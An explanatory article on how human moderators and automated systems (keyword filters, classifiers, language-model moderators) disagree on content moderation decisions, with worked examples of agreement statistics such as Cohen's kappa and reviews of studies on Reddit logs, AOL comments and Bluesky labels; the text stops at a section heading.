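# Disagreement between human moderators and AI systems in content moderation

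## How people and automated systems share moderation decisions

Content moderation means deciding whether a post breaks the written rules of a platform or community, called its policy, and what to do about it. On most large services, both people and software make these decisions, often on the same post, and they sometimes disagree. A disputed case is a post on which two or more decision-makers took opposite actions. The software or the person may have made a mistake, or the policy may allow both answers.

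Software has long done part of this work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traces the history from spam filters and lists of banned words to Facebook's use of machine learning against extremist material in 2017. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. When the pandemic sent many human moderators home in 2020, platforms relied more on automation, and they never fully went back. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes the company reducing its paid moderators as it turns to AI first.

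### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a member of an online gardening community writes under a photograph of a vegetable bed, "Touch my tomatoes again, Martin, and I will kill you. We all know which house is yours." The community's policy forbids threats of violence and posts that reveal where a member lives.

Software probably checks a post before a person does. TikTok (2021) wrote that in the US and Canada, an automated check at upload flagged possible violations for its safety staff. If the staff confirmed a violation, TikTok removed the video, told the creator why and offered an appeal; otherwise the video went live. In the same announcement, TikTok introduced automatic removal at upload for some kinds of violation. Gatchalian (2025) reported in *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users* that by February 2025, TikTok's systems were removing 85% of the 1.6 million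 videos flagged each day before any moderator saw them.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. The same prediction about the tomato post could therefore lead to any of these three actions. A moderator who thinks the post should not have been deleted may agree with the prediction and object only to the setting that turned it into a deletion.

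If the post reaches a human moderator, the moderator keeps it up, takes it down or escalates it to someone more senior. The term "escalation" also covers software sending a post to a person. After a removal, the author can usually appeal. TSPA, the professional association for trust-and-safety staff, considers appeals necessary because nearly every automated system has some known rate of error. It notes that platforms tend to rely less on automation for appeals, which are meant to check earlier decisions.

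### Keyword filters, classifiers and language models

The oldest kind of automated system is the keyword filter, which acts on posts that contain a listed word or pattern. The chat service Discord lets the people who run a community enter up to 1,000 terms in a rule. The filter can then block a matching message before it appears, alert the moderators or temporarily suspend the writer. An asterisk widens the match, so "ana" with an asterisk on each side catches "bananas". A moderator of the gardening community who listed "kill" in that way would block the tomato post, along with posts that mention "weedkiller" or "skill". Rules can also be more careful. The documentation of Scored, a small discussion platform, gives the example of removing a post only if its title contains "yoda" but not "lemons" and its author's score is under 350.

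Even an elaborate rule checks only characters and simple facts about the account. Discord concedes that the harm often lies in the intent behind a word rather than in the word. The classic failure is blocking a harmless word because it contains a banned string, which trust-and-safety staff call the Scunthorpe problem after an English town whose name contains one. Users can also easily evade a filter that lists only the ordinary spelling by writing, for example, "k1ll you".

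A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to violate a policy, commonly between 0 and 1. People label thousands of examples as violating or acceptable, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit those labels. The model can detect phrasings that nobody put on a list, but it never receives the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the classifier as inferring the rule from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak (2025) attributes many inconsistencies to this extra layer between the policy and the decision.

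Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, point out that the people who label training data disagree among themselves, and that relabelling old data after a policy change is often impractical. A moderator who overrules a classifier may therefore be disagreeing with a judgement that a labeller made two years earlier under a different version of the rules.

Cut-offs determine what a platform does with a post at each score. In TSPA's example, the platform automatically removes anything that scores above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. A person would review the tomato post if it scored 0.86, but with the same model and a removal cut-off of 0.8, the platform would remove it automatically. The score expresses confidence that a post violates the policy, not how severe the violation would be, so a near-certain case of mild spam can score higher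 than a doubtful death threat.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases another. Over-removal is taking down a post that the policy allows, and under-removal is leaving up one that it forbids. Meta gives an example with three images: a piece of false health information, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-copy in which two changed words make the headline true. Matching too loosely deletes the accurate version, while matching too strictly misses the screenshot. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would require much higher confidence before removing content. For a given model, that change reduces over-removal and increases under-removal.

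The newest arrangement is the language-model moderator, a large language model that is given the policy and a post and asked for a decision. OpenAI's version returns its reasoning with its decision, and a platform can change the policy by editing the text, without relabelling or retraining. Reddit has begun to offer its volunteer moderators a similar tool, Rules Hub. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes how it uses language models to compare posts with the intent of a community's written rules. Moderators choose whether a matching post goes to their queue, is filtered or is removed automatically. More than 700 communities had tested it by August 2026, though Reddit did not yet think it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

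Such a model works from whatever its prompt contains. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the post and the account's name, biography and stated country. What Martin wrote just before the tomato post would help the model judge it, but the model has that text only if whoever built the prompt included it. The paper also applies a cut-off to a probability taken from the model, so a language-model moderator can have the same threshold problem as a classifier.

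Palla and colleagues review experiments in which using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing capitals and spacing, shifted a model's performance. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that, in moderation, small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter the decision on the same post. Two teams could therefore paste in what they regard as the same policy and get different answers.

Platforms often run these systems in sequence. OpenAI found in 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform its policy-reading model, which was also slow and expensive to run on everything. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the larger model examines. In this arrangement, "the AI's decision" may come from several systems, and posts that the classifiers don't select never reach the larger model.

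### Professionals and volunteers

Platforms also differ in who moderates them. Facebook and TikTok rely on contracted professionals who apply one policy across the whole platform, while Reddit and Discord depend heavily on unpaid community members, who also write their community's rules and configure its filters. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) draw this contrast in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* and note that it leaves volunteers with a great deal of responsibility and a patchwork of tools. On Reddit, employees enforce the platform-wide policy and volunteers enforce the rules of their own communities (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024). An employee and a volunteer can therefore take opposite actions on the tomato post and both be correct under the policy they were applying.

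A human moderator and an automated filter may also disagree because they looked at different evidence. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers who each receive a queue of posts and sometimes judge a post simply by looking at it. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 Reddit moderators, who together oversee more than 400 communities, and most reported regularly leaving the review queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation of the same item. A volunteer who reads the whole thread has evidence that the filter did not have, and that alone may explain why their decisions differ.

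### How the arrangement shapes the record

Platforms combine people and software in a handful of ways, and the choice determines which disagreements anyone can later find.

Under a remove-first arrangement, the software takes a post down and a person may review it afterwards. A human decision that reverses an automated one is called an override. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit comment that a word filter removed, one moderator restored and another moderator removed again. The restoration was an override, and the second removal was a disagreement between two people. Reddit's volunteer moderators have relied on this kind of filter for years. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as moderators for more than a year to study how volunteers use it. An override can happen only if someone checks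 the removal, so a removal that nobody reviewed looks the same in the records as one that every moderator would have endorsed.

If no moderator checks an automated decision, the person who wrote the post may appeal, and a successful appeal then records the disagreement. TikTok, for example, tells people when it removes their content, gives the reason and offers a way to appeal. Appeal records lean heavily towards over-removal, since people have no reason to appeal against a decision that left their post up. They also leave out mistaken removals that people don't bother to appeal.

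Publishing first and reviewing later produces the opposite gap. A post goes live unless the initial automated check catches it, and people review it only if something draws their attention, such as a user's report or a large audience. TikTok, for instance, may send widely viewed videos to its moderators for another look. A moderator who removes such a post reverses the software's implicit decision to allow it, but unless the platform stored the result of the initial check, its log shows only the human removal.

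Some services hold a post until a person approves it. YouTube's *Learn about comment settings* explains that channel owners can hold no comments, "potentially inappropriate" ones, a broader range of those, or all comments. Held comments stay out of public view unless the owner approves them. Each approval can look like an override in a log, but the software only held the comment for review, and under the "hold all" setting it did so without assessing the comment. Counting approvals of held posts as machine errors therefore makes the filter look far less accurate than it is.

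The remaining arrangement is triage, in which software sorts possible violations into a queue and people decide. Reddit's queue gathers users' reports, posts caught by a community's own filter rules and material from the platform's spam detection. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes routing by language and expertise, then ranking by potential for offline harm and likely reach. Triage can leave two labels on one post, the software's score or flag and the person's decision. If they disagree, they are called conflicting parallel labels. A score of 0.86 conflicts with a decision to keep the post only if someone has chosen a cut-off for removal that 0.86 meets. The comparison is clearer when the software and the person each give a verdict on the same posts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes tests of this kind, which compare a new system's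 decisions with those of experienced reviewers before deployment.

### Four things to disagree about

Alipour and colleagues list ambiguity in interpreting content and in applying rules among the sources of legitimate disagreement between moderators. In practice, it helps to divide disagreements a little further, into those about what the post means, which rule applies, whether the case is serious enough, and what to do about it. A decision about the tomato post can go wrong at each of these points.

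A human moderator and an AI system can disagree about what a message means. A volunteer who has read the thread knows that Martin had just confessed to eating two of the tomatoes, and that he and the message's author have traded insults for years. A language-model moderator given only the two sentences has what looks like a death threat followed by a remark about the victim's house. Giving the model the thread might end the disagreement, but rewriting the policy probably would not.

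Suppose both decision-makers classify the post as hostile. One applies the rule against threats. The other classifies the threat as bluster but applies the rule against revealing where members live, because the post says "we all know which house is yours". Both remove the post, so a record of their actions shows agreement. The difference becomes apparent later, when the author asks which rule the post broke or when the two rules carry different penalties.

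A human moderator and an AI system might agree on what a post means and on the rule, but disagree about how serious the post is. If the policy forbids "credible" threats, somebody has to decide whether a threat made in a quarrel over vegetables is credible, and whether the mention of the house makes it so. More context may help, but reasonable people who have all the context can still draw the line in different places. A clearer definition or a worked example in the policy would help more.

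Moderators can also disagree about the remedy. The EU's Digital Services Act, as quoted by Wisniak, counts demotion, loss of advertising income and account suspension as moderation, along with removal, and a Reddit moderator can also lock a thread to prevent further replies. Two moderators who agree that the post is a mild breach of the threat rule may still respond differently, one deleting it and the other locking the thread and sending the author a private message. Research data often omit this kind of dispute. Alipour and colleagues, for example, kept only approvals and removals from Reddit's logs, so a moderator who locked the thread but left the post up would not appear in their data as having taken a side.

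## Counting disagreements between moderators and AI

Suppose an AI system and a human moderator each judge the same 10,000 posts without knowing the other's decisions. The AI removes 300 posts and the moderator removes 250, including 150 that the AI also removes. Each post then falls into one of four groups: removed by both, only by the AI, only by the moderator, or by neither.

| | Moderator removes | Moderator keeps | Total |
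|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| AI keeps | 100 | 9,600 | 9,700 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

The AI and the moderator disagreed about the 150 posts that only the AI removed and the 100 that only the moderator removed. The table doesn't show who was right about them.

The simplest summary is percentage agreement, the share of posts on which the moderator and the AI took the same action. Here it is (150 + 9,600) / 10,000, or 97.5%. The figure is this high even though the moderator would have kept half of what the AI removed, and the AI left up 40% of what the moderator would have removed. Nearly all the agreement comes from the 9,600 posts that both left up. A system that never removed anything would also agree with this moderator 97.5% of the time, because it would match her on all 9,750 posts that she kept.

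### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe how the image-sharing platform uses it to check whether the people and models labelling its content apply a policy consistently. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two decision-makers would reach if each kept their own removal rate but picked posts at random. In the example, the AI removes 3% of posts and the moderator 2.5%. By chance, they would both remove 0.03 × 0.025 = 0.00075 of the posts and both keep 0.97 × 0.975 = 0.94575, so p_e is 0.9465. Kappa is therefore (0.975 − 0.9465) / (1 − 0.9465), or about 0.53.

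A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. This pair achieved slightly over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The system that never removes anything scores exactly 0.

Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose the 10,000 posts had come from a queue in which about half broke the rules, and the AI had removed 5,000 and the moderator 4,950, with 4,850 removed by both. There would be just as many disputed cases and agreement would still be 97.5%, but kappa would be 0.95.

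*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides an example close to the rare case. In this audit of Twitter, three native speakers independently labelled each of 540,000 tweets. On the subset they also checked for scams, raw agreement exceeded 97%, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across eight languages (the study used Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two labellers). Raw agreement on adult content also exceeded 97%, but kappa averaged 0.71. The study attributes the low kappa for scams both to their rarity and to real difficulty in labelling them consistently.

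Kappa can also understate agreement. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and found most of it correct. They agreed on most items, but kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator had given the same answer every time. The study therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one answer dominates.

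For moderation, I would not expect AC1 to rescue anyone.

In the opening example it is 0.97, the same as for the system that never removes anything. The four counts are more useful than any single coefficient because a reader can calculate all of these measures from them, as well as the share of AI removals that the moderator disputes.

### Which way they disagree

If the two disputed counts were swapped, so that the AI alone removed 100 posts and the moderator alone removed 150, agreement and kappa would stay the same, but the AI would be more lenient than the moderator instead of stricter. The first system's extra removals harm people whose posts are taken down, while the second system's omissions harm people who read the threats it leaves up. A report on disagreement therefore needs both disputed counts.

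In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) took 1.25 million comments from news sites, each already rated by several members of the public. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic or very toxic, then asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question. The crowd called 7.6% of the comments toxic and Haiku called 22.3% toxic, with a kappa of 0.25. The published rates imply that, for every 10,000 comments, there were about 1,740 that only Haiku called toxic and about 265 that only the crowd did.

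People also disagreed with one another on these comments. When Yue and Vance compared one randomly chosen rater with the majority of the others, kappa was only 0.43. Haiku's kappa of 0.25 looks less poor compared with that figure than with a perfect score of 1.

Disagreements can also be concentrated in certain kinds of post, which their overall direction doesn't show. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the sentence when "they" replaced "you". Replies address people more often than opening comments do, so a community where people mostly talk to each other would get more of these false alarms than one where they mostly post announcements. Neither kappa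 nor the two disputed counts would show this, so the disagreements have to be broken down by kind of post.

A remove-or-keep table also doesn't show disagreements like the one over the tomato post, which the moderator and the AI might both remove, but under different rules. A larger table, with a row and a column for each rule, would show them. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* treats acting under the wrong policy as a separate kind of error.

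### Users, AI and professionals on ten real comments

In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared three sets of decisions on comments posted on AOL, a US news portal. OpenWeb, the company whose software runs AOL's comment sections, supplied the data. Its AI system had given each comment an initial status, and a paid professional moderator had made the final decision. OpenWeb also surveyed 863 registered users, who weren't shown either decision, about whether each comment should stay up or come down.

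The analysis covers ten comments, two in each of five categories. One category is doxxing, which means exposing someone's private details. Users skipped a few answers, leaving 8,588 decisions.

| Comment | AI status | Professional | Users who would leave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, first | Publish | Publish | 82.4% |
| Violence, second | Hold | Block | 50.5% |
| Personal attack, first | Publish | Publish | 83.0% |
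| Personal attack, second | Hold | Block | 56.4% |
| Doxxing, first | Publish | Publish | 90.9% |
| Doxxing, second | Publish | Block | 77.7% |
| Sexually explicit, first | Publish | Publish | 45.4% |
| Sexually explicit, second | Publish | Block | 66.6% |
| Hate speech, first | Publish | Block | 58.0% |
| Hate speech, second | Hold | Publish | 50.3% |

The AI and the professionals differed on four of the ten comments, including both hate speech items. The professionals were stricter on three of these. On the second hate speech comment, the AI referred it for human approval before publication, a professional approved it, and users split almost evenly.

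Users agreed with the AI in 64.67% of their decisions (kappa = 0.189) and with the professionals in 54.31% (kappa = 0.086). Readers can easily check the first kappa from Barnoy's counts.

| | AI: publish | AI: hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: leave up | 4,327 | 1,351 | 5,678 |
| User: remove | 1,683 | 1,227 | 2,910 |
| Total | 6,010 | 2,578 | 8,588 |

1. Observed agreement is (4,327 + 1,227) / 8,588 = 0.6467.
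2. Users left up 66.12% of comments and the AI's status was "publish" for 69.98%, so chance agreement on publishing is 0.6612 × 0.6998 = 0.4627.
3. Chance agreement on removing or holding is 0.3388 × 0.3002 = 0.1017.
4. Total chance agreement is 0.4627 + 0.1017 = 0.5644.
5. Kappa is (0.6467 − 0.5644) / (1 − 0.5644) = 0.0823 / 0.4356 = 0.189.

When users disagreed with a professional, two-thirds of the time they wanted to keep a comment that the professional had blocked. Their disagreements with the AI were more evenly split, but slightly more often they wanted to remove a comment that the AI had marked for publication.

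Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the AI, 118 agreed more often with the professionals, and 222 agreed equally with both. Barnoy puts the average gap at 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.2 to 11.4. The whole gap comes from the four comments on which the AI and the professionals differed, and more than half of it comes from the second doxxing comment. The interval reflects only uncertainty about which users answered the survey, and a different set of ten comments could easily have moved the result outside it.

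### "Toxic but not enough"

The survey also asked users for their reasons, mostly from a list of options. The most common reason for leaving a comment up was that it was not toxic (38.2%). Another 34.8% gave a reason like "toxic but not enough to justify removal", 7.8% appealed to free speech, and 1.5% mentioned missing context.

The second answer accounts for nearly 2,000 decisions in which users saw something wrong with a comment but still wanted to keep it. Counting the 2,910 decisions to remove as well, users found fault in at least 57% of all their decisions but chose removal in only 34%. Many of the users who wanted to keep a comment they found fault with may have agreed with the professional about what it meant, but disagreed about how bad a comment has to be before it is removed. A better toxicity detector would not resolve that disagreement.

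Users gave one of the five violation categories as the reason for 84.4% of their decisions to remove a comment. They chose the category that the study had assigned to the comment in only 60.7% of those cases, and users who agreed on removal often disagreed about which rule the comment broke.

### What the AI's status meant

The table shortens the status "publish and moderate" to "publish". This status put the comment online and sent it to a professional for checking, so if the professional then blocked it, the workflow had run as OpenWeb intended. Treating the status as a final verdict would count every such block as an AI mistake. The alternative status held the comment until a person approved it, so it was not a final decision to remove the comment either.

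Barnoy included only comments that had both an AI status and a professional decision, so the study does not cover comments that the software settled alone. Each comment had only one professional decision, and a second professional might have decided differently, particularly on hate speech.

The survey participants saw the text without the thread, the article's headline or the commenter's name. OpenWeb ran the survey and collected the data from volunteers among its own registered users, with some input from Barnoy at the planning stage. The study used only two comments per category, chosen as typical examples, so it cannot show that AI and professionals generally disagree more about hate speech than about violence. The four-in-ten figure is also not an estimate of how often they disagree across AOL. Barnoy also rejects the conclusion that the AI must be more accurate or legitimate because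 users agreed with it more.

### Overrides exist only where someone looked

Barnoy had a decision from every party on every comment. Ordinary moderation records, including Reddit's logs, seldom offer that.

Suppose moderators check a random 100 of the AI's 300 removals and reverse 50. Dividing those 50 reversals by all 300 removals gives a rate of 17%, which treats the 200 unchecked removals as correct. Dividing by the 100 checked removals gives the correct rate, 50%, but only because the moderators chose them at random. If they had checked only the removals that drew complaints, the rate would apply only to those removals, and reversal rates from appeals have the same weakness. Checking removals also wouldn't uncover the 100 posts that the AI kept and the moderator would have removed.

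Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,000 posts that the platform's default service had labelled as some kind of harm. The service combines automated labels with ones that people apply. Two of the researchers judged each post and a third broke ties. They agreed with the service that the post was unsafe in 83.7% of cases. By this measure alone, the service seemed to work fairly well.

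The researchers also judged 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network. They found 27 unsafe posts, of which the service had labelled only six. It had labelled nothing else in the sample, so all 21 disagreements were unsafe posts it had missed. Overall agreement was 97.9%, while kappa works out at about 0.36. The share of unsafe posts the service catches is uncertain because the sample contained only 27. The 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 41%, and even at the top of that range the service would miss most unsafe posts.

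### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

A moderator who reads the AI's verdict before deciding does not provide an independent second opinion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people chose labels for quotations. All five agreed in 8% of cases without help, and in 38% when the interface already highlighted labels suggested by a language model. The increase does not necessarily mean that people became better at the task, because they had all seen the same suggestions.

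The effect is not always so large. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, then labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to showing the labels. This may be a sensible way to save time, but with two annotators and so few texts, the small drop in agreement is weak evidence that the model's answers had little influence. Neither study concerned moderation, and experiments on overreliance test more directly whether people accept wrong recommendations.

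Even modest influence can distort the count. Suppose seeing the verdict persuades the moderator in the opening example to accept 50 of the 150 AI removals she would otherwise have disputed. Agreement rises from 97.5% to 98%, and kappa from 0.53 to 0.66, even though the AI's decisions have not changed.

### Blind double review

Blind double review of a random sample deals with both problems. The platform draws posts at random from everything people have published or tried to publish, including posts that no one reported and no software flagged. It hides the AI's score and action from the moderators, and any clues to them, such as the queue name. Two moderators then judge each post separately under the same policy. The platform compares their decisions with each other and with the AI's only after both have finished.

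Agreement between two moderators provides a baseline for judging an AI's agreement with them. If two moderators reach a kappa of 0.55 with each other, an AI that reaches 0.53 with each of them disagrees about as much as a colleague would. If the moderators reach 0.85, the same AI disagrees with them more than ordinary human variation would explain. Pinterest reviews the policy or the training when agreement between labellers is low. Tian and colleagues measure correctness separately, against specialists' labels, because labellers who share a misunderstanding can agree and all be wrong.

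Reviewers should see the conversation around a post but not the AI's verdict on it. In the Bluesky study, the researchers judged replies without the thread above them and often noted that they needed more context. They agreed with the service's labels on 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies. Singh and colleagues suggest that Bluesky's moderators may have had context that the researchers lacked, so some of the service's apparent errors may not have been errors.

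The main difficulty is that a random sample contains few violations, so people must label many posts to find enough of them. Tonneau and colleagues found just 58 hateful tweets among 30,000 random ones in English. Across their eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about three.

A platform can learn more from the same amount of reviewing by sampling removed and kept posts at different rates. In the opening example, it could review all 300 posts that the AI removed and a random 2,000 of the 9,700 that it kept. The moderator would remove about 21 of those 2,000. Each of the 2,000 represents 4.85 kept posts, so the platform would estimate about 102 missed violations in total, close to the true 100. The platform should shuffle the two groups together before the review, or the moderator will soon work out which posts the AI removed.

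Without those weights, kappa would be 0.60 instead of 0.53, because the 2,300 reviewed posts contain a much larger share of removals than the original 10,000.

Searching for posts that resemble known violations is an even faster way to find examples of what a system misses. Singh and colleagues matched 336 labelled Bluesky image posts with similar unlabelled posts, and found that at least 36 of the unlabelled posts were unsafe. This method cannot give the overall miss rate, because nobody knows how likely each post was to enter the sample.

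Reviewers make mistakes too, especially after hundreds of harmless posts in a row. TSPA describes mixing already-reviewed cases into the normal queue to see whether moderators handle them correctly. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if an annotator missed any.

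## Finding disputed cases in moderation logs

Existing moderation logs record what each moderator did when two happened to act on the same comment, so they can reveal disagreements without a blind double review, which a platform would have to plan and pay for. Reddit communities, called subreddits, can publish their logs by inviting an account called publicmodlogs, which reposts the entries to a public feed. Alipour and colleagues collected five years of these logs from 24 subreddits, with 4,272,178 approvals and removals covering about 3.7 million comments.

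Volunteers took 55.9% of those actions and bots took 44.1%. The bots include AutoModerator, a tool built into Reddit that applies rules its volunteers write, many of which are lists of words and patterns to match. The researchers discarded everything after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because language models might have changed how moderators behaved. The logs are therefore evidence about keyword filters and scripts, and provide little evidence about the language-model moderators that Reddit is now introducing.

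### What counts as a disputed case

A case consists of all the approvals and removals of one comment. It is disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the comment. It is not disputed if the same volunteer removes the comment and later restores it, or if two volunteers both remove it. Bots count as moderators, so every case falls into one of four groups.

| | Only people acted | At least one bot acted |
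|---|---|---|
| Disputed | One volunteer removes a comment and another restores it | AutoModerator removes a comment and a volunteer restores it |
| Undisputed | A volunteer removes a comment and nobody reverses it | AutoModerator removes a comment and nobody reverses it |

If a filter removes a comment, one volunteer restores it, and another removes it again, the case counts as a dispute involving a bot. That puts it in the same category as simple corrections of a filter, even though the two volunteers also disagreed with each other.

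Alipour and colleagues separated bots from people by searching account names for strings such as "auto", "bot" and "modlogs", and counted 67 bots and 783 people. Like other keyword filters, this search can produce false matches, such as counting a volunteer called Abbott as a bot. The researchers acknowledge that some accounts may be in the wrong group.

### Treating the last action as correct

Scoring a decision requires a reference label, the decision that counts as correct. Alipour and colleagues use the last action in each case because it is the one that persisted on the platform. The last action is a good record of what happened to the comment but much weaker evidence of what the community's policy required, since the overruled moderator may have had the better argument or may not have wanted to dispute one comment with a colleague.

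Some of these cases may involve no disagreement. Almost 40% of the comments entered the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If a volunteer removes 200 comments while a thread is out of control and a colleague restores them the next morning, they count as 200 disputed cases under the definition, even though nobody disagreed about any of them.

Approvals of held comments can inflate the count of disputed cases too. In the disputed material, the researchers found a bot's notice that began "We are spam filtering all comments by default". If that community's log recorded each hold as a removal, every approval by a volunteer would have created a disputed case. A platform that keeps its own logs can avoid both problems by recording holds separately from removals and marking which actions belong to the same bulk operation.

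### How many cases moderators dispute

Disputed cases account for 578,251 of the 4,272,178 actions, or 13.54%. Alipour and colleagues summarise this as one in seven moderation cases, but 13.54% is the share of actions, not cases. Each disputed case contains at least two actions, so there can be at most about 289,000 disputed cases among the 3.7 million comments, which is under 8%.

The bots' share presents a more serious difficulty. Of the 578,251 disputed actions, 266,786 (46.14%) reportedly belong to cases that include at least one bot, and the rest to cases with only people. The study also classifies the sequence of actions in each disputed case by who acted first and last.

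| First and last moderator | Share of disputed sequences |
|---|---|
| Bot, then person | 87.00% |
| Person, then person | 7.79% |
| Bot, then bot | 4.47% |
| Person, then bot | 0.73% |

By this count, a bot took part in at least 92% of disputes. One figure counts actions and the other counts sequences, so both could in principle be right. But the disputes without a bot, at most 8% of the total, would then have to account for 54% of the disputed actions. If every dispute with a bot had the minimum of two actions, disputes among people would need to average more than 27 each, and even more if disputes with bots were longer. It is hard to believe that volunteers routinely approved and removed the same comment that many times.

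As worded, the figures do not plausibly reconcile. They would fit if 46.14% were the share of disputed actions that bots took. If every dispute had exactly two actions, the sequences in the table would imply a bot share of about 48%, and a few extra actions by people would lower it to 46%. This definition is inferred from the arithmetic and does not appear in the paper. The discrepancy matters because Alipour and colleagues wrote in the abstract they published in May 2026 that almost half of disputed cases involved automated decisions, whereas nearly all of them did if the sequence figures are right.

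### Bots remove and people restore

When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95.49% of the time. When a person acted first, they approved the comment 68.67% of the time. In 93.46% of the sequences that went from a bot to a person, the bot removed the comment and the person approved it next. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots.

The last percentage largely follows from the definition of a disputed case, because once a bot has removed a comment, only an approval can turn the case into a dispute. It is therefore not an error rate. Judging the bots requires counting all their actions, about 1.88 million. No more than 266,786 of those were in disputed cases on either reading of the figure above, so people disputed at most about 14% of what the bots did. It is unknown how many of the remaining actions anyone checked.

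AutoModerator removed a comment in which a user wrote "fellow europoor here" and joked about keeping some body fat until spring. "Europoor" is a mocking word for Europeans, and it was on a filter's list of racist terms. The filter matched the word as intended, but the user was applying it to himself. More precise matching would not prevent this mistake, so the moderators would have to drop the word from the list or have somebody read each comment that contains it.

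The other removal was a plain matching error. A community had banned discussion of transgender topics, and its filter included the string "tren". AutoModerator removed a comment about people who were "too entrenched in education" because "entrenched" contains that string. Matching "tren" only as a separate word would have prevented this and still blocked the listed term.

People restored both comments. In political communities, however, volunteers rarely disputed removals by filters for words such as "idiot" and "insane", even when a user was describing himself as scrolling through comments "like an idiot". That removal seems as mistaken as the "europoor" one. The volunteers may have wanted a strict filter, or they may not have looked at the removal. Either way, the case appears in the log as undisputed.

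The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and two related tools will eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions, though Reddit has promised to leave existing workflows alone until it has tested the replacements with moderators. According to Android Authority, moderators can try a Rules Hub rule on older posts before they switch it on. Such a trial could have exposed the "tren" problem in advance, whether a keyword filter or a language model was enforcing the rule.

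### Senior moderators reverse junior ones

For disputes between people, the researchers compared how long each volunteer had been a moderator. They knew the joining dates of 465 of the 783 people, which gave them 11,587 pairs of opposite actions on the same comment. The moderator who reversed an action was on average 51 days more senior than the one who took it, with a 95% interval from 37 to 65 days.

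Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but newer volunteers hesitating to overrule senior ones would explain the data equally well. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it has no judgement of the comments apart from the moderators' own actions. It uses the last action as the reference label, so whoever makes the final reversal is correct by definition. The average gap of 51 days is also modest for moderators whose joining dates span more than a decade, and junior moderators could still have reversed senior ones many times.

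### Which rules cause disputes

Moderators and bots can attach a reason to an action, but only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a usable reason. The researchers grouped about 29,000 wordings of these reasons into 472 clusters and assigned each cluster by hand to a type of rule. They left out reviews of whole threads.

Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%), harassment (7%) and doxxing were also more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones. Brigading is when users of one community descend on another to sway its discussions. Suicide made up 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disputed removals for spam, links or formatting, since anyone can check a rule such as a limit on title length.

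These percentages describe what the disputes were about, not how likely a trolling case is to be disputed. For example, if moderators disputed a tenth of all cases, and trolling made up 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones, they would have disputed about 18% of trolling cases.

The recorded reason may also have come from the bot. If a bot removes a post as "possible hate speech" and a volunteer reverses the removal, the case counts as a hate speech dispute, but the cause may be a poor word list rather than disagreement about what hate speech is. The pattern also varies between communities. In gaming communities such as r/KotakuInAction, 61% of cases under the general heading of "content" were disputed, which the researchers attributed to ineffective keyword filters.

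Many of the disputed comments were complaints about the moderators, their bans or Reddit's own staff, which the reasons don't mention. A volunteer deciding whether to remove such a comment has an interest in the outcome, and no classifier of harmful language would detect that interest.

### Measuring how hard a comment is

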